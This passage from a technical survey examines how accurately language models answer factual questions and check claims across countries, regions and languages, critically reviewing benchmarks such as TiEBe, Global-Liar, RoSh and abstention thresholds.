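Gaps between countries also appear when the questions are about events. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, started from the Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events for each year. They collected the news articles that those pages cite and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 17,370 English questions from them. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers from nine models, and its marks agreed with a human's on 88.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

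Of the 22 countries, 12 scored at least 20 points below the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the countries furthest behind. Almeida and colleagues then kept only events from before 2023, which were early enough to be in every model's training data. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40. Recency therefore explains little of the gap for events, so it is less likely to explain all of the Nigerian gap in statistics.

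Accuracy on these older events rose with the size of a country's economy. The rank correlation with GDP was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. The correlation with population was only 0.15, so a large population does not seem to help much. The link with GDP may not hold for other kinds of fact. Moayeri and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.19) between total GDP and errors on the statistics they tested.

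Almeida and colleagues also translated the questions into local languages. In 10 of the 16 countries where English is not the main language, accuracy changed by less than 3 points on average. It fell sharply for Ethiopia in Amharic and for Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin. As in the Nigerian test, language mattered most where models have little text to learn from.

Wikipedia, the reference here, covers countries unevenly. Its pages produced 4,242 questions about the UK and 59 English ones about Papua New Guinea. The questions also differ from country to country, whereas those about fertility or unemployment are the same for every country. If Wikipedia lists only the biggest events in a poorly covered country but many minor ones in the UK, the British questions will be harder and the true gap even larger than the measured one. *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for whole lists of facts drawn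 from Wikipedia, has a similar imbalance. Models scored worst on African and Asian content, but 78% of the questions concern North America, so those low scores hardly affect the overall score.

### When official sources disagree

All these scores depend on a single correct answer, but many official statistics have several. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if the current birth rates at each age stayed the same. For Nigeria, the National Population Commission reports 4.8, based on births in the three years before its survey.

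A web search for the 2023 rate could turn up other figures. Macrotrends, a site that republishes statistics, gives 5.076 in *Nigeria Fertility Rate 1950-2024*. A later version of the page, *Nigeria Fertility Rate (1950-2025)*, gives 4.48 for 2023 and 5.01 for 2024. A rise of nearly 12% in one year is implausible for a rate that had been falling slowly, and the page probably combines two different series. The survey's three-year period doesn't explain the differences, because the older page has rates above 5 for 2021, 2022 and 2023, while the newer one has rates below 4.6 for 2022 and 2023.

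The underlying reason is that nobody counts all of Nigeria's births. The survey found that 28% of children under five had a birth certificate and another 12% were registered without one, which leaves about 60% unregistered. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total (births per woman)* (2026) reproduces the World Bank's explanation that, where registration is unreliable, the rates generally come from extending the trends in earlier censuses or surveys. Different surveys and ways of extending the trend will then give different rates.

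Suppose a model gives Nigeria's 2023 rate as 5.1. The answer passes the 2% test that Gao and colleagues used if the reference is 5.076, but fails if it is 4.8. On the WorldBench measure, the error is about 0.005 against 5.076 and 0.06 against 4.8. A disagreement between reference values can therefore make an answer fail a strict right-or-wrong test, even though it adds only a small error on a measure of distance.

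This can bias a comparison between countries. Where nearly all births are registered, the published rates should be close together, so a model that repeats any of them will usually be marked correct. But a model can repeat a reputable figure and still be marked wrong where registration is incomplete. Some of a measured accuracy gap may therefore come from weaker records in poorer countries.

Afolabi and colleagues reduce the problem by naming the survey or census in the Nigerian questions and by using one source per indicator for all countries in the 54-country test. This makes the marking consistent but narrows the task, because a model must recall what one particular source reported, and a good estimate from elsewhere may not count.

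### Whether looking up the figures would help

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models miss these statistics because the numbers are in tables inside PDF reports, while most training text is prose. They predict that retrieving figures from official tables would work better than more pretraining. They also call for adding African statistics to training data, but they tested neither remedy.

Earlier results on retrieval are mixed. Moayeri and colleagues tested a Cohere model with and without web documents. Retrieval cut its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. This strongly supports the idea that retrieval helps, but it comes from a single model.

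Web search did much less for the US county statistics. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on numerical questions from 6.2% to 15.5% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 12.8%. On the other questions, it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47.0% to 35.6% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 56.8%. (Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but they measure it against a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.) These 2025 models searched the open web, where county figures are hard to find. Systems that query a statistical database directly avoid that problem.

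Even a perfect lookup depends on the choice of table. For Nigeria's fertility rate, a system connected to the household survey would return 4.8, while one connected to a different series could return 5.1. Both answers would be grounded, but a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the other existed unless the system also named its source and the period covered.

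## News claims from six regions: the Global-Liar experiments

Official statistics can test a model's accuracy on numbers, but many of the falsehoods people see are claims in the news or on social media, such as a fake quotation from a politician. A checker can compare a model's verdicts on these claims with those of professional fact-checkers. In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) collected 600 claims to test whether models are equally accurate on claims from different parts of the world.

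### The claims and the first results

The Global-Liar set has 100 claims from each of six regions. Half are false claims that the news agency AFP debunked, and half are true statements from leading newspapers in the region. All are in English, although the researchers translated nearly half of the false Latin American ones. They count Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and Asia-Pacific, Europe and North America as the Global North.

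Because the true and false claims come from different sources, a model could do fairly well just by distinguishing the style of a newspaper article's opening from that of a viral post. Reports in big newspapers are also likely to be in the training data, which may be why the models almost never called a true claim false. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 made no such mistake on the 150 true claims from before its training cutoff, but it accepted 27 of the 150 false ones.

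On those 300 older claims, four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 79.3% accuracy for the Global North and 65.3% for the Global South. The best of them, GPT-4 from March 2023, scored 96% on North America and 64% on Africa.

### The claim alone, Wikipedia, or the right article

A regional gap could mean that the models lack information or that claims from some regions are harder to judge. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* by varying how much evidence a model had. They replaced 48 claims whose articles were missing or too short, then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Each model had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear" without explanation.

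In the simplest condition, the model received only the claim. In another, it worked as an agent that could make up to 15 requests to Wikipedia, each for an article or one section of an article. In the last, it received the correct article, shortened to at most 2,000 characters. For a false claim, this was AFP's debunking, and for a true claim, it was the news report the claim came from.

With the correct article, every model scored between 97% and 100% in every region. Accuracy in the other two conditions, in percent, was:

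| | GPT-4o, claim alone | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude 3.5, claim alone | Claude 3.5, Wikipedia | Llama 3.3, claim alone | Llama 3.3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 19 | 66 | 24 | 67 | 58 |
| Latin America | 60 | 25 | 82 | 40 | 83 | 82 |
| Middle East | 63 | 26 | 85 | 38 | 76 | 76 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 42 | 87 | 46 | 84 | 85 |
| Europe | 76 | 33 | 92 | 69 | 87 | 87 |
| North America | 75 | 52 | 97 | 74 | 96 | 93 |
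| Global South | 55.3 | 23.3 | 77.7 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| Global North | 74.7 | 42.3 | 92.0 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

With the article, Claude scored 99.0% for the North and 98.3% for the South, nearly closing the 14.3-point gap it had when given only the claim. The models probably had trouble with the African claims because they lacked the information, since they would have struggled even with the article if the claims had been badly worded or wrongly labelled. However, correct evidence doesn't always remove a gap. One remained when other researchers gave models the right facts about companies.

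The article condition is also much easier than real fact-checking. The model only has to read AFP's verdict and repeat it, so the test measures grounding in AFP's work and can't show whether AFP was right. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar pattern for 15 models and more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checker PolitiFact.

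A real system must first find the right article. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six open models could judge whether a social media post matched an existing fact-check. Their average F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed matches against false ones, was 67 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 61 when they were in different languages. In a separate test, search models returned some fact-checks far too often, which makes rarer ones easier to miss.

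Wikipedia was a poor substitute for the right article because many viral rumours and local events never get an entry. The lookup tools were also clumsy. When GPT-4o checked remarks about "rich Africans" attributed to Vladimir Putin, it requested two sections of his page that didn't exist, then read one on his public image and answered "false". The verdict was correct, but that section probably didn't establish whether the remarks were genuine.

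Coelho and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia widened the regional gap, but the widening is clear only for Claude, whose gap doubled to 29 points. GPT-4o's gap stayed at about 19 points, and Llama's grew from 13.7 to 16.3 points, a change of eight claims out of 600.

### What an "unclear" verdict should cost

All these scores count "unclear" as wrong. Separating the verdicts changes the picture considerably:

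| | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share of definite verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claim alone | 390 | 26 | 184 | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5, claim alone | 509 | 42 | 49 | 92.4% |
| Claude 3.5, Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.3, claim alone | 493 | 100 | 7 | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3, Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 | 83.5% |

No model's definite verdicts became less reliable with Wikipedia. Claude gave 24 wrong verdicts in this condition, while random guessing would give about 300. Coelho and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude as worse than random guessing here because they scored 32.8% and 48.5% overall, which is misleading for anyone worried about wrong verdicts.

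The hesitation still had a real cost. With Wikipedia, Claude gave 18 fewer wrong verdicts but also 218 fewer right ones. Suppose a right verdict earns one point, "unclear" earns nothing and a wrong verdict costs k points. Claude's totals are then

claim alone: 509 − 42k

Wikipedia: 291 − 24k

and Wikipedia comes out ahead only if k is above 218/18, or about 12. For GPT-4o the figure is about 10, and for Llama it is 2.4. Counting "unclear" as wrong therefore exaggerates the damage, but under most reasonable penalties Claude and GPT-4o were still better off without Wikipedia. Claude's extra caution wasn't well aimed either. About 92% of the verdicts it gave up, on balance, were right ones, the same share as among its definite verdicts overall.

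Most of Claude's 29-point gap came from "unclear" verdicts, although the published counts of these are not split by region. With Wikipedia, Claude failed to give the right verdict on 198 southern claims and 111 northern ones, a difference of 87. It gave only 24 wrong verdicts in total, so even if all of them were on southern claims, "unclear" verdicts would still account for 63 of the 87. Leaving a claim unresolved is a milder fault than misleading people, but someone checking a rumour in Nairobi would still get less help than someone in Toronto.

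The same scoring rule can make a more careful model look worse. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's wrong verdicts on the older Global-Liar claims fell from 27 to 22, but its accuracy also fell, from about 82% to 75%, because it answered "unclear" on 54 claims instead of 28.

Mirza and colleagues recommend treating "unclear" as a separate category, partly because of a test in which they removed the option. On the claims that the March version of GPT-4 had called unclear, its forced answers had an F1 of 78, compared with 91 for its original verdicts on the other claims. This suggests that GPT-4, unlike Claude with Wikipedia, answered "unclear" on the harder claims. It doesn't show that forcing an answer makes a model less accurate, because the two scores come from different groups of claims.

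The simplest fair approach is to report right, wrong and unclear verdicts separately for each region. If a single score is necessary, an unclear verdict can score between a right one and a wrong one. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) rates claims from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), with 0 for too little information, and squares the difference between the model's rating and the reference. Calling a false claim true then gives an error of 4, while answering 0 gives an error of 1.

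The choice of metric can change which model looks best. On 1,000 claims from early 2026, without web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly sorted 81.4% into three categories, while Claude Opus 4.6 correctly sorted only 62.2%. But Claude had a lower average squared error (0.453 against 0.632), presumably because it was more often unsure where Gemini was confidently wrong.

### How large a gap 100 claims can show

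With 100 claims per region, some of any gap may be luck. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n claims each, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Given only the claim, Llama 3.3 judged 96 of 100 North American claims correctly and 67 of 100 African ones. The gap is 29 points with a standard error of 5.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 39 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

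The interval assumes that someone chose those two regions in advance. Comparing the highest and lowest scores after testing six regions tends to overstate the gap. Africa had the lowest score for all three models, both on the claim alone and with Wikipedia, which is some evidence that the gap is real. But all three judged the same 100 African claims, so if those claims happened to be unusually hard, every model would have done badly. Only more claims can settle this, and testing more models on the same ones would not help much.

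Smaller gaps need far larger tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂, a test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims per region. For accuracies of 90% and 87%, this gives about 1,770 claims per region, or more than 10,600 for six regions. With only 100 per region, and one region at 90%, the other would have to be about 15 points lower for the test to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

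Global-Liar is big enough to detect the very large gaps of 2024, but it would miss many smaller gaps that still matter. The same limitation applies to the near-perfect scores with the correct article. Claude's remaining gap of 0.7 points comes from two claims, and the data are consistent with no gap or with one of about 2.5 points.

### Newer models and web search

The claims in Global-Liar date from 2017 to 2023, before the training cutoffs of all three models that Coelho and colleagues tested. The models may therefore have already seen some of the claims, along with AFP's verdicts. Rothermel and colleagues found that, without search, the average squared error of the models they tested rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's cutoff to above 0.8 on later ones. A model that always answered "not enough information" would score close to 1. Results on old claims probably overstate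 how well a model can judge a new rumour from memory.

Newer models gain much more from looking things up. With web search, Claude Opus 4.6's error on the early 2026 claims fell from 0.453 to 0.183, and the share of claims it put in the right category rose from 62.2% to 89.6%. GPT-5.2's share rose from 42.0% to 77.1%. GPT-4o, which had done badly with Wikipedia, had about the same error with search as without. This suggests that its poor results with Wikipedia were partly due to its limited skill at using sources, not only to Wikipedia's coverage.

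*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) also found large gains from web search, which raised Grok 4.3's overall F1 from 54 to 84. It used claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to posts on X. Models had to answer true or false, so they couldn't lose points by giving neither answer, as Claude and GPT-4o had.

Both tests compare languages, and the differences vary by model. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.172 on English claims and 0.188 on those in other languages, while GPT-5.2 had 0.261 and 0.393. On political claims, the F1 of Grok 4.3 with search ranged from 80.2 in Spanish to 88.5 in Japanese, with English at 86.1. Language is a poor proxy for region because an English claim may well concern Nigeria or India, so these results can't show whether the gap between Africa and North America has closed.

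In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) gathered true and false claims from fact-checking sources in eight regions, fetched five web pages for each claim and had a model classify the claim as factual or not. Accuracy was highest for the United States and uneven elsewhere. For several regions, including Iran, Nepal and Pakistan, accuracy tended to be best when the search was in the local language.

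The system also rejected many true claims. It had no "unclear" option, and Khan and colleagues think it probably rejected claims when it didn't find clear support for them. If so, it could mark true local news from a country with little online coverage as false, which is worse than marking it "unclear".

### The same claims in eight languages

Global-Liar compares claims from different regions in one language. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, so a difference between languages can't come from some facts being better known than others.

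All 1,500 claims follow 18 simple sentence patterns, according to Ahmad and colleagues' own breakdown. Nearly three quarters state that two places are twin cities, that two places share a border, or that a place has a certain official language. The claims therefore aren't really news, although the researchers describe them as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts.

Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing one 0.5. Five of the eight models show the range:

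| | English | Average of the other seven | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.523 (Arabic) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.585 (Arabic) |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.862 (Chinese) |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.642 (Arabic) |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.820 (Chinese) |

(The average for DeepSeek-67B is recalculated from its scores in each language, because the published figure of 0.861 matches the average without Arabic.)

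Language alone can therefore reduce a small model to guessing, but it makes little difference to some larger ones. Llama-70B is a compressed version of Llama 3.3, which had a 29-point gap between North America and Africa when every claim was in English. The two tests use different claims and scores, so their gaps are not directly comparable. Still, region seems to matter much more than language for this model, which fits the NaijaFacts finding that missing knowledge was the larger problem.

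Some of the measured language gap comes from the test itself. The translations fill in templates without adjusting the grammar, so some of the Polish sentences have the wrong noun endings. A software fault also initially deleted all Arabic, Chinese and Russian text before it reached DeepSeek-67B, so the model was judging blank claims. If uncorrected, the fault would have led the study to report a large language gap unrelated to what the model knew. Fixing it raised the Chinese score from 0.501 to 0.855.

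Ahmad and colleagues also asked whether the small models lacked the facts in other languages or failed to use them. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe scored 0.871 while the model's own verdicts scored 0.523, so the activations contained information that the model didn't use in its verdicts.

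Their remedy, RoSh, moves the activations for a claim to where the English version would be:

new h = (h − μ) × R + μₑ

Here h is the activation, μ is its average in the other language and μₑ is the average in English. R is the rotation that best lines up the claims with their English counterparts.

A simplified example with two numbers per claim shows why this works. Suppose the model bases its verdict on the first number only. In English, true claims are at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). Only the second number separates these, so the model's verdicts are no better than chance. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), turns (4, 7) into (−1, 2), and a clockwise quarter turn moves that to (2, 1), the same point as the English version.

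The researchers fitted the correction on half the claims and tested it on the other half. The correction raised Llama-3B's Arabic score from 0.523 to 0.841 and closed 75% of the language gap on average across the eight models. When they deliberately matched claims with the wrong English counterparts, the average score outside English fell to 0.621, below the 0.820 without any correction, so the gain depends on matching claims with the right counterparts.

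RoSh needs access to a model's internals and several hundred claims in both languages, and those claims may be hard to find for the languages that need the correction most. It also can't add facts. If a model's training data didn't include an event in Malawi, the correction won't help it judge a claim about that event in Chichewa, because its English activations don't contain the answer either.

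## Company facts from 15 stock indices: when correct evidence does not close the gap

In the news experiment, the right article nearly removed the gap between regions. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) reports a different result for questions about companies. Models answered less accurately about companies on some stock markets than on others, and the difference remained even when they were given a correct paragraph. That would mean good sources alone do not make a model equally reliable everywhere, but the paper's own tables leave that conclusion in doubt.

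### The companies and the questions

The two Bloomberg researchers collected 2,135 companies from Wikipedia's pages on 15 stock indices, which are lists of companies that represent a market. The set includes 498 companies from the United States, 458 from Japan, 33 from Ghana and 23 from Chile. The lists don't strictly match index membership, since Japan's Nikkei 225 index tracks only 225 companies.

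Each company's headquarters, founding year, industry and key people came from its Wikipedia infobox, the panel of key facts beside an article. Each fact became two multiple-choice questions, one that named the company and asked for the fact, and one that gave the fact and asked for the company. For example, one question might ask for Apple's founding year, with the options 1968, 1976, 1984 and 1993. The reverse question would ask which company was founded in 1976, with the options Intel, Apple, Dell and Nvidia. The wrong options came from companies with similar descriptions.

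The reverse question was harder for some models. Llama 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, answered 67% of the company-to-fact questions correctly and 57% of the reverse ones. GPT-5 mini scored 89% on both.

Six models answered under four conditions: no context, the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article (correct context), another company's paragraph with the name changed to the target company's (misleading context), and another company's paragraph with its own name left in (distracting context).

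### Accuracy by market

Without context, every model was more accurate on large, mostly English-speaking markets than on smaller ones. The paper shows accuracy for each index only in charts, but its tables group indices with similar no-context accuracy, which still shows how wide the gaps were. This table gives two models' percent accuracy in their weakest and strongest groups, without context and then with correct context. Each no-context figure is the midpoint of its group's range.

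| Fact | Claude Sonnet 4, weakest | Claude Sonnet 4, strongest | GPT-5, weakest | GPT-5, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 22 → 21 | 76 → 85 | 93 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| Industry | 77 → 76 | 96 → 97 | 80 → 79 | 99 → 100 |
| Key people | 25 → 30 | 84 → 95 | 84 → 92 | 97 → 98 |
| Headquarters | 52 → 62 | 98 → 98 | 80 → 88 | 99 → 99 |

Havaldar and Santus found that the differences between markets remained after accounting for company revenue. But they ranked each company only against others in the same index, so a top Ghanaian company counted as equal in size to a top American one. Their check therefore can't rule out that models have learned less about smaller companies.

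### The convergence argument

Havaldar and Santus's central argument is that accuracy should converge across markets if evidence corrects errors regardless of what a model learned in training. Accuracy did not converge, so they conclude that models make better use of evidence about companies they learned about in training.

Suppose a model's accuracy without context is b, and context corrects a share c of its errors without spoiling any right answers. Its new accuracy is

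b + (1 − b) × c

With c = 0.9, a market at 40% rises to 94% and one at 80% rises to 98%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 4, and would close completely only if c were 1. Higher scores with context in markets with higher baselines are therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion, which depends on whether c differs between markets.

For Claude Sonnet 4 on founding years, c is roughly zero in the weakest group, about 20% in the four middle groups and 38% in the strongest. This gives the argument some support. But c is strangely low in every group, given that the model only had to find a year in a short paragraph.

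### Whether the paragraphs contained the answers

Havaldar and Santus controlled for one obvious explanation, that the opening paragraph often omits what the infobox states. In the correct-context condition, they dropped questions whose paragraph lacked the founding year, the headquarters city or the key person's surname. This removed 86.0% of the questions about key people, 61.0% of those about founding years and 29.6% of those about headquarters. They did not filter the industry questions because they assumed that every opening paragraph includes something about the company's business.

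The filter is crude because it looks for a matching word or number, not the fact itself. A paragraph that mentions the Tokyo Stock Exchange would pass as naming a Tokyo headquarters. The share of questions removed also varied widely by market. The filter dropped 19% of the American headquarters questions and 73% of the Ghanaian ones. Judging from the printed margins of error, the weakest headquarters group probably had only about eight questions left.

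For key people, it removed Ghana completely. A group at just under 60% without context appears in the misleading-context table but not in the correct-context one, so Ghana seems to have been GPT-5's weakest market for that fact. The convergence test therefore left out a market with a lot of room to improve.

### Signs of an error in the tables

The scores with correct context are hard to believe even after filtering. Llama 8B scored between 13% and 40% on founding years across groups, even though the paragraph contained the correct year and guessing among four options would score 25%. On industry, correct context left all six models within one percentage point of the no-context midpoint in every group. Yet distracting paragraphs overturned between 27% and 57% of Llama 8B's correct industry answers, so the text it was given clearly affected its answers.

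The scores also moved further from the no-context midpoint where the filter removed more questions. Averaged over all models and groups, they moved by less than 1 point for industry, where the filter removed nothing, and by about 2 points for headquarters, 4 for founding year and 15 for key people, where it removed the most. The tables would show this pattern if they repeated the no-context scores for the questions that passed the filter, instead of giving the scores with context.

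That explanation is an inference from the published numbers. According to the text, correct context improved accuracy for every model, and the charts may use the right data. But we can't conclude from the tables that evidence failed to close the gap. Havaldar and Santus have released the benchmark, so others could rerun the test.

Oddly, the summary table also puts GPT-5 below the smaller GPT-5 mini, with 73% on fact-to-company questions and 78% on company-to-fact questions, against 89% on both for GPT-5 mini. Havaldar and Santus looked for a fault in the evaluation and found none. But the same row gives an odds ratio of 1.01, which would mean almost equal accuracy in both directions, whereas 73% and 78% give a ratio of about 0.76. In the appendix, GPT-5's weakest and strongest groups also score at or above GPT-5 mini's for all four facts. The low score is therefore probably a mistake in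 the summary table. This is a reason to distrust the paper's comparisons of model size, but it doesn't undermine the gap between markets when models were given no context, which appeared in all six models.

### Why the news experiment came out differently

The same formula gives very different results for the two studies. In the news experiment by Coelho and colleagues, the correct article removed about 92% of Claude 3.5's errors on claims from the Global South and 88% of its errors on claims from the Global North, so the share c was high in both groups.

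If the company tables are right, differences in study design could explain some of the contrast. The article for a false news claim already stated the verdict, whereas a company paragraph may mention a city without saying that the headquarters is there. The industry questions needed a further step because the researchers had sorted companies into 11 broad sectors, so a paragraph might call a company a brewer when the expected answer was "Consumer Staples". Coelho and colleagues also told models to use the article, while Havaldar and Santus told them to use the context "if helpful".

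None of this readily explains why Llama 8B would miss most of the years stated in the text it was given. The news result is better evidence of what happens when a model receives a document that clearly answers the question.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), models predicted people's answers to international surveys, and retrieved information often improved both average accuracy and equality between countries. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,064 questions about local culture, written from local sources in 11 languages. Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by only 4 to 5 points and left DeepSeek-V3.2 at 18.5%. These small gains may be due as much to the search missing relevant pages as to the models misreading the pages it found.

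### Misleading and corrupted evidence

A model that relies on its context will also repeat the context's mistakes. In one example, Havaldar and Santus took the paragraph about Johnson & Johnson and replaced the company's name with Apple's. The result described Apple as a pharmaceutical company based in New Brunswick, New Jersey. A model that copies from it will give Apple's industry as health care, an answer that is grounded in the supplied text and false. (Another part of the appendix describes a different method, in which only the fact in question changes, so it is unclear exactly what the models read.)

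The misleading paragraphs described another company under the name of the company in the question. On industry questions, they overturned 86% to 95% of the answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had got right without context, depending on the group, and 53% to 67% of those that GPT-5 had got right. GPT-5 could largely ignore the text when it kept the other company's real name, losing at most 4% of its correct answers.

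Answering correctly beforehand gave models little protection against misleading paragraphs. GPT-5 had given the correct founding year for essentially every company in one group, yet misleading paragraphs overturned 59% of its answers there. Weaker markets were not consistently more vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 43% of its correct headquarters answers in its weakest group and 75% in its strongest.

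These rates count every right answer that became wrong, whether or not the model chose the option the paragraph suggested. A model guessing among four options would lose 75% of its correct answers on a second try, and Llama 8B lost between 52% and 81% on founding years, which is not far from that. If a model was mostly guessing, a high rate is only weak evidence that it copied the paragraph's suggestion.

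Real evidence is more likely to have gaps or a few altered details than to describe the wrong company throughout. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested such flaws with 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. Each claim came with a fact-checking article from which a model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most relevant to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, and altering details in the most relevant sentences.

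Altering details in the evidence reduced accuracy the most. The heavier alterations cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80% to 17% in English and from 71% to 24% in German. Swapping in unrelated sentences at the milder setting lowered the German score only to 67%. Missing evidence can prompt a model to answer "not enough evidence", but an altered date or name gives it no such signal.

The accuracy figures don't support Shah's conclusion that losses widen in languages with less training data. Llama lost 63 points in English, but it couldn't have lost that many in Greek or Romanian, where it started at only 25% and 18%. The starting scores are also hard to compare because the languages have different claims and different shares of false ones. Translating the Greek claims into English gives a cleaner comparison. It raised Llama's accuracy with undamaged evidence from 25% to 64%, so much of Llama's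 trouble with Greek came from the language.

### Declining to answer when the evidence is weak

A system can avoid some of these errors by declining to answer when its evidence looks weak. Telling the model to do so may not be enough. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that this fails in small RAG models when the context is misleading. An alternative is to apply an abstention rule outside the model.

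In *GeoRisk-RAG*, Ravi, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) built such a rule for wildfire questions, where advice for one town may be wrong for the next. Ashland, Oregon, bans planting highly flammable trees and shrubs within 30 feet of a building, but Bend, also in Oregon, does not. The system identifies the place in the question and the place each passage is about, then looks both up in Wikidata, a public database that records which places contain which. It measures their distance as the number of steps from each place up to the smallest area that contains both, and gives priority to the closest passages.

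The system's response depends on how the two places are related. Take a question about Oregon:

- If the passage is about Oregon, the system answers.
- If the passage is about the whole United States, or only about Portland, it answers with a warning that the evidence covers a larger or smaller area.
- If the passage is about California, it declines.

Ravi and colleagues tested the system on 449 questions from official wildfire pages, about half of which depended on location. On those, it answered confidently from unsuitable evidence 0.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for standard RAG. Another language model judged the answers. A simpler system that only matched place names had a rate of 2.3%, and its margin of error overlaps with the full system's, so much of the gain didn't need the hierarchy.

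The system rarely declined when it had enough evidence to answer (3.0% of location-dependent questions), partly because it could answer with a warning instead. For example, when asked about early wildfire detection in Albuquerque, it found nothing on the city and answered from evidence about New Mexico, with a warning, while the other systems all declined.

A stricter rule would have discarded many good answers, because the judge marked 69% of standard RAG's answers correct even when its evidence was about the wrong place. The rule also checks only whether a passage concerns the right place, so a false passage about Oregon would pass. All the questions were about the United States, and Ravi and colleagues don't report how often the system declined in each region. In principle, places with fewer documents should get more warnings and refusals.

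### What one threshold can cost a region

Many systems decline on the basis of confidence instead, answering only when the model's estimated chance of being right is above a threshold. Suppose a developer applies the same threshold to 1,000 questions from each of two regions, with these invented results:

| | Wrong without threshold | Answered with threshold | Wrong with threshold | Right answers withheld |
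|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 100 (10%) | 850 | 34 (4%) | 84 |
| Region B | 400 (40%) | 300 | 24 (8%) | 324 |

Errors fall in both regions, and the gap in error rates shrinks from 30 points to 4. But people in region B now get answers to 30% of their questions, compared with 85% in region A. They also lose more than half of the right answers they had before, while people in region A lose about 9%. A report that gave only the accuracy of the answers shown would omit these losses and make the threshold look like a success for region B.

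Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured a similar effect between languages. Three commercial models classified short requests, such as asking for the time, and sent any with a confidence below 0.9 to a person. One model, gpt-6-luna, handled 59% of requests itself in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese, and misclassified few of those in any language. Even among requests that a model classified correctly in both languages, the English version met the threshold more often, by about 9 to 12 percentage points on average across the three models. Translating the requests into English first nearly removed that difference.

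Setting a separate threshold for each group can give them all the same error rate, but it doesn't give them equal service. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a group with a structurally higher error rate will still get fewer answers. When Yao and colleagues allowed a 5% error rate in every language, the share of requests the models handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

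When confidence is a poor guide to correctness, models may have to leave most questions unanswered to limit their errors. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam-style questions in English and 16 African languages. To keep their errors no higher than in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 in the African languages, compared with 0.82 in English.

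A confidence threshold may not make the remaining answers reliable. For most models that Chen and colleagues tested, only 20% to 50% of answers given with a stated confidence above 90% were right. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) tested earlier classifiers and found that declining to answer more often could lower accuracy for the groups where it was already lowest. It also found that narrowing the accuracy gap between groups before adding a threshold can reduce this harm.

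## Long answers checked claim by claim: FActScore and Multi-FAct

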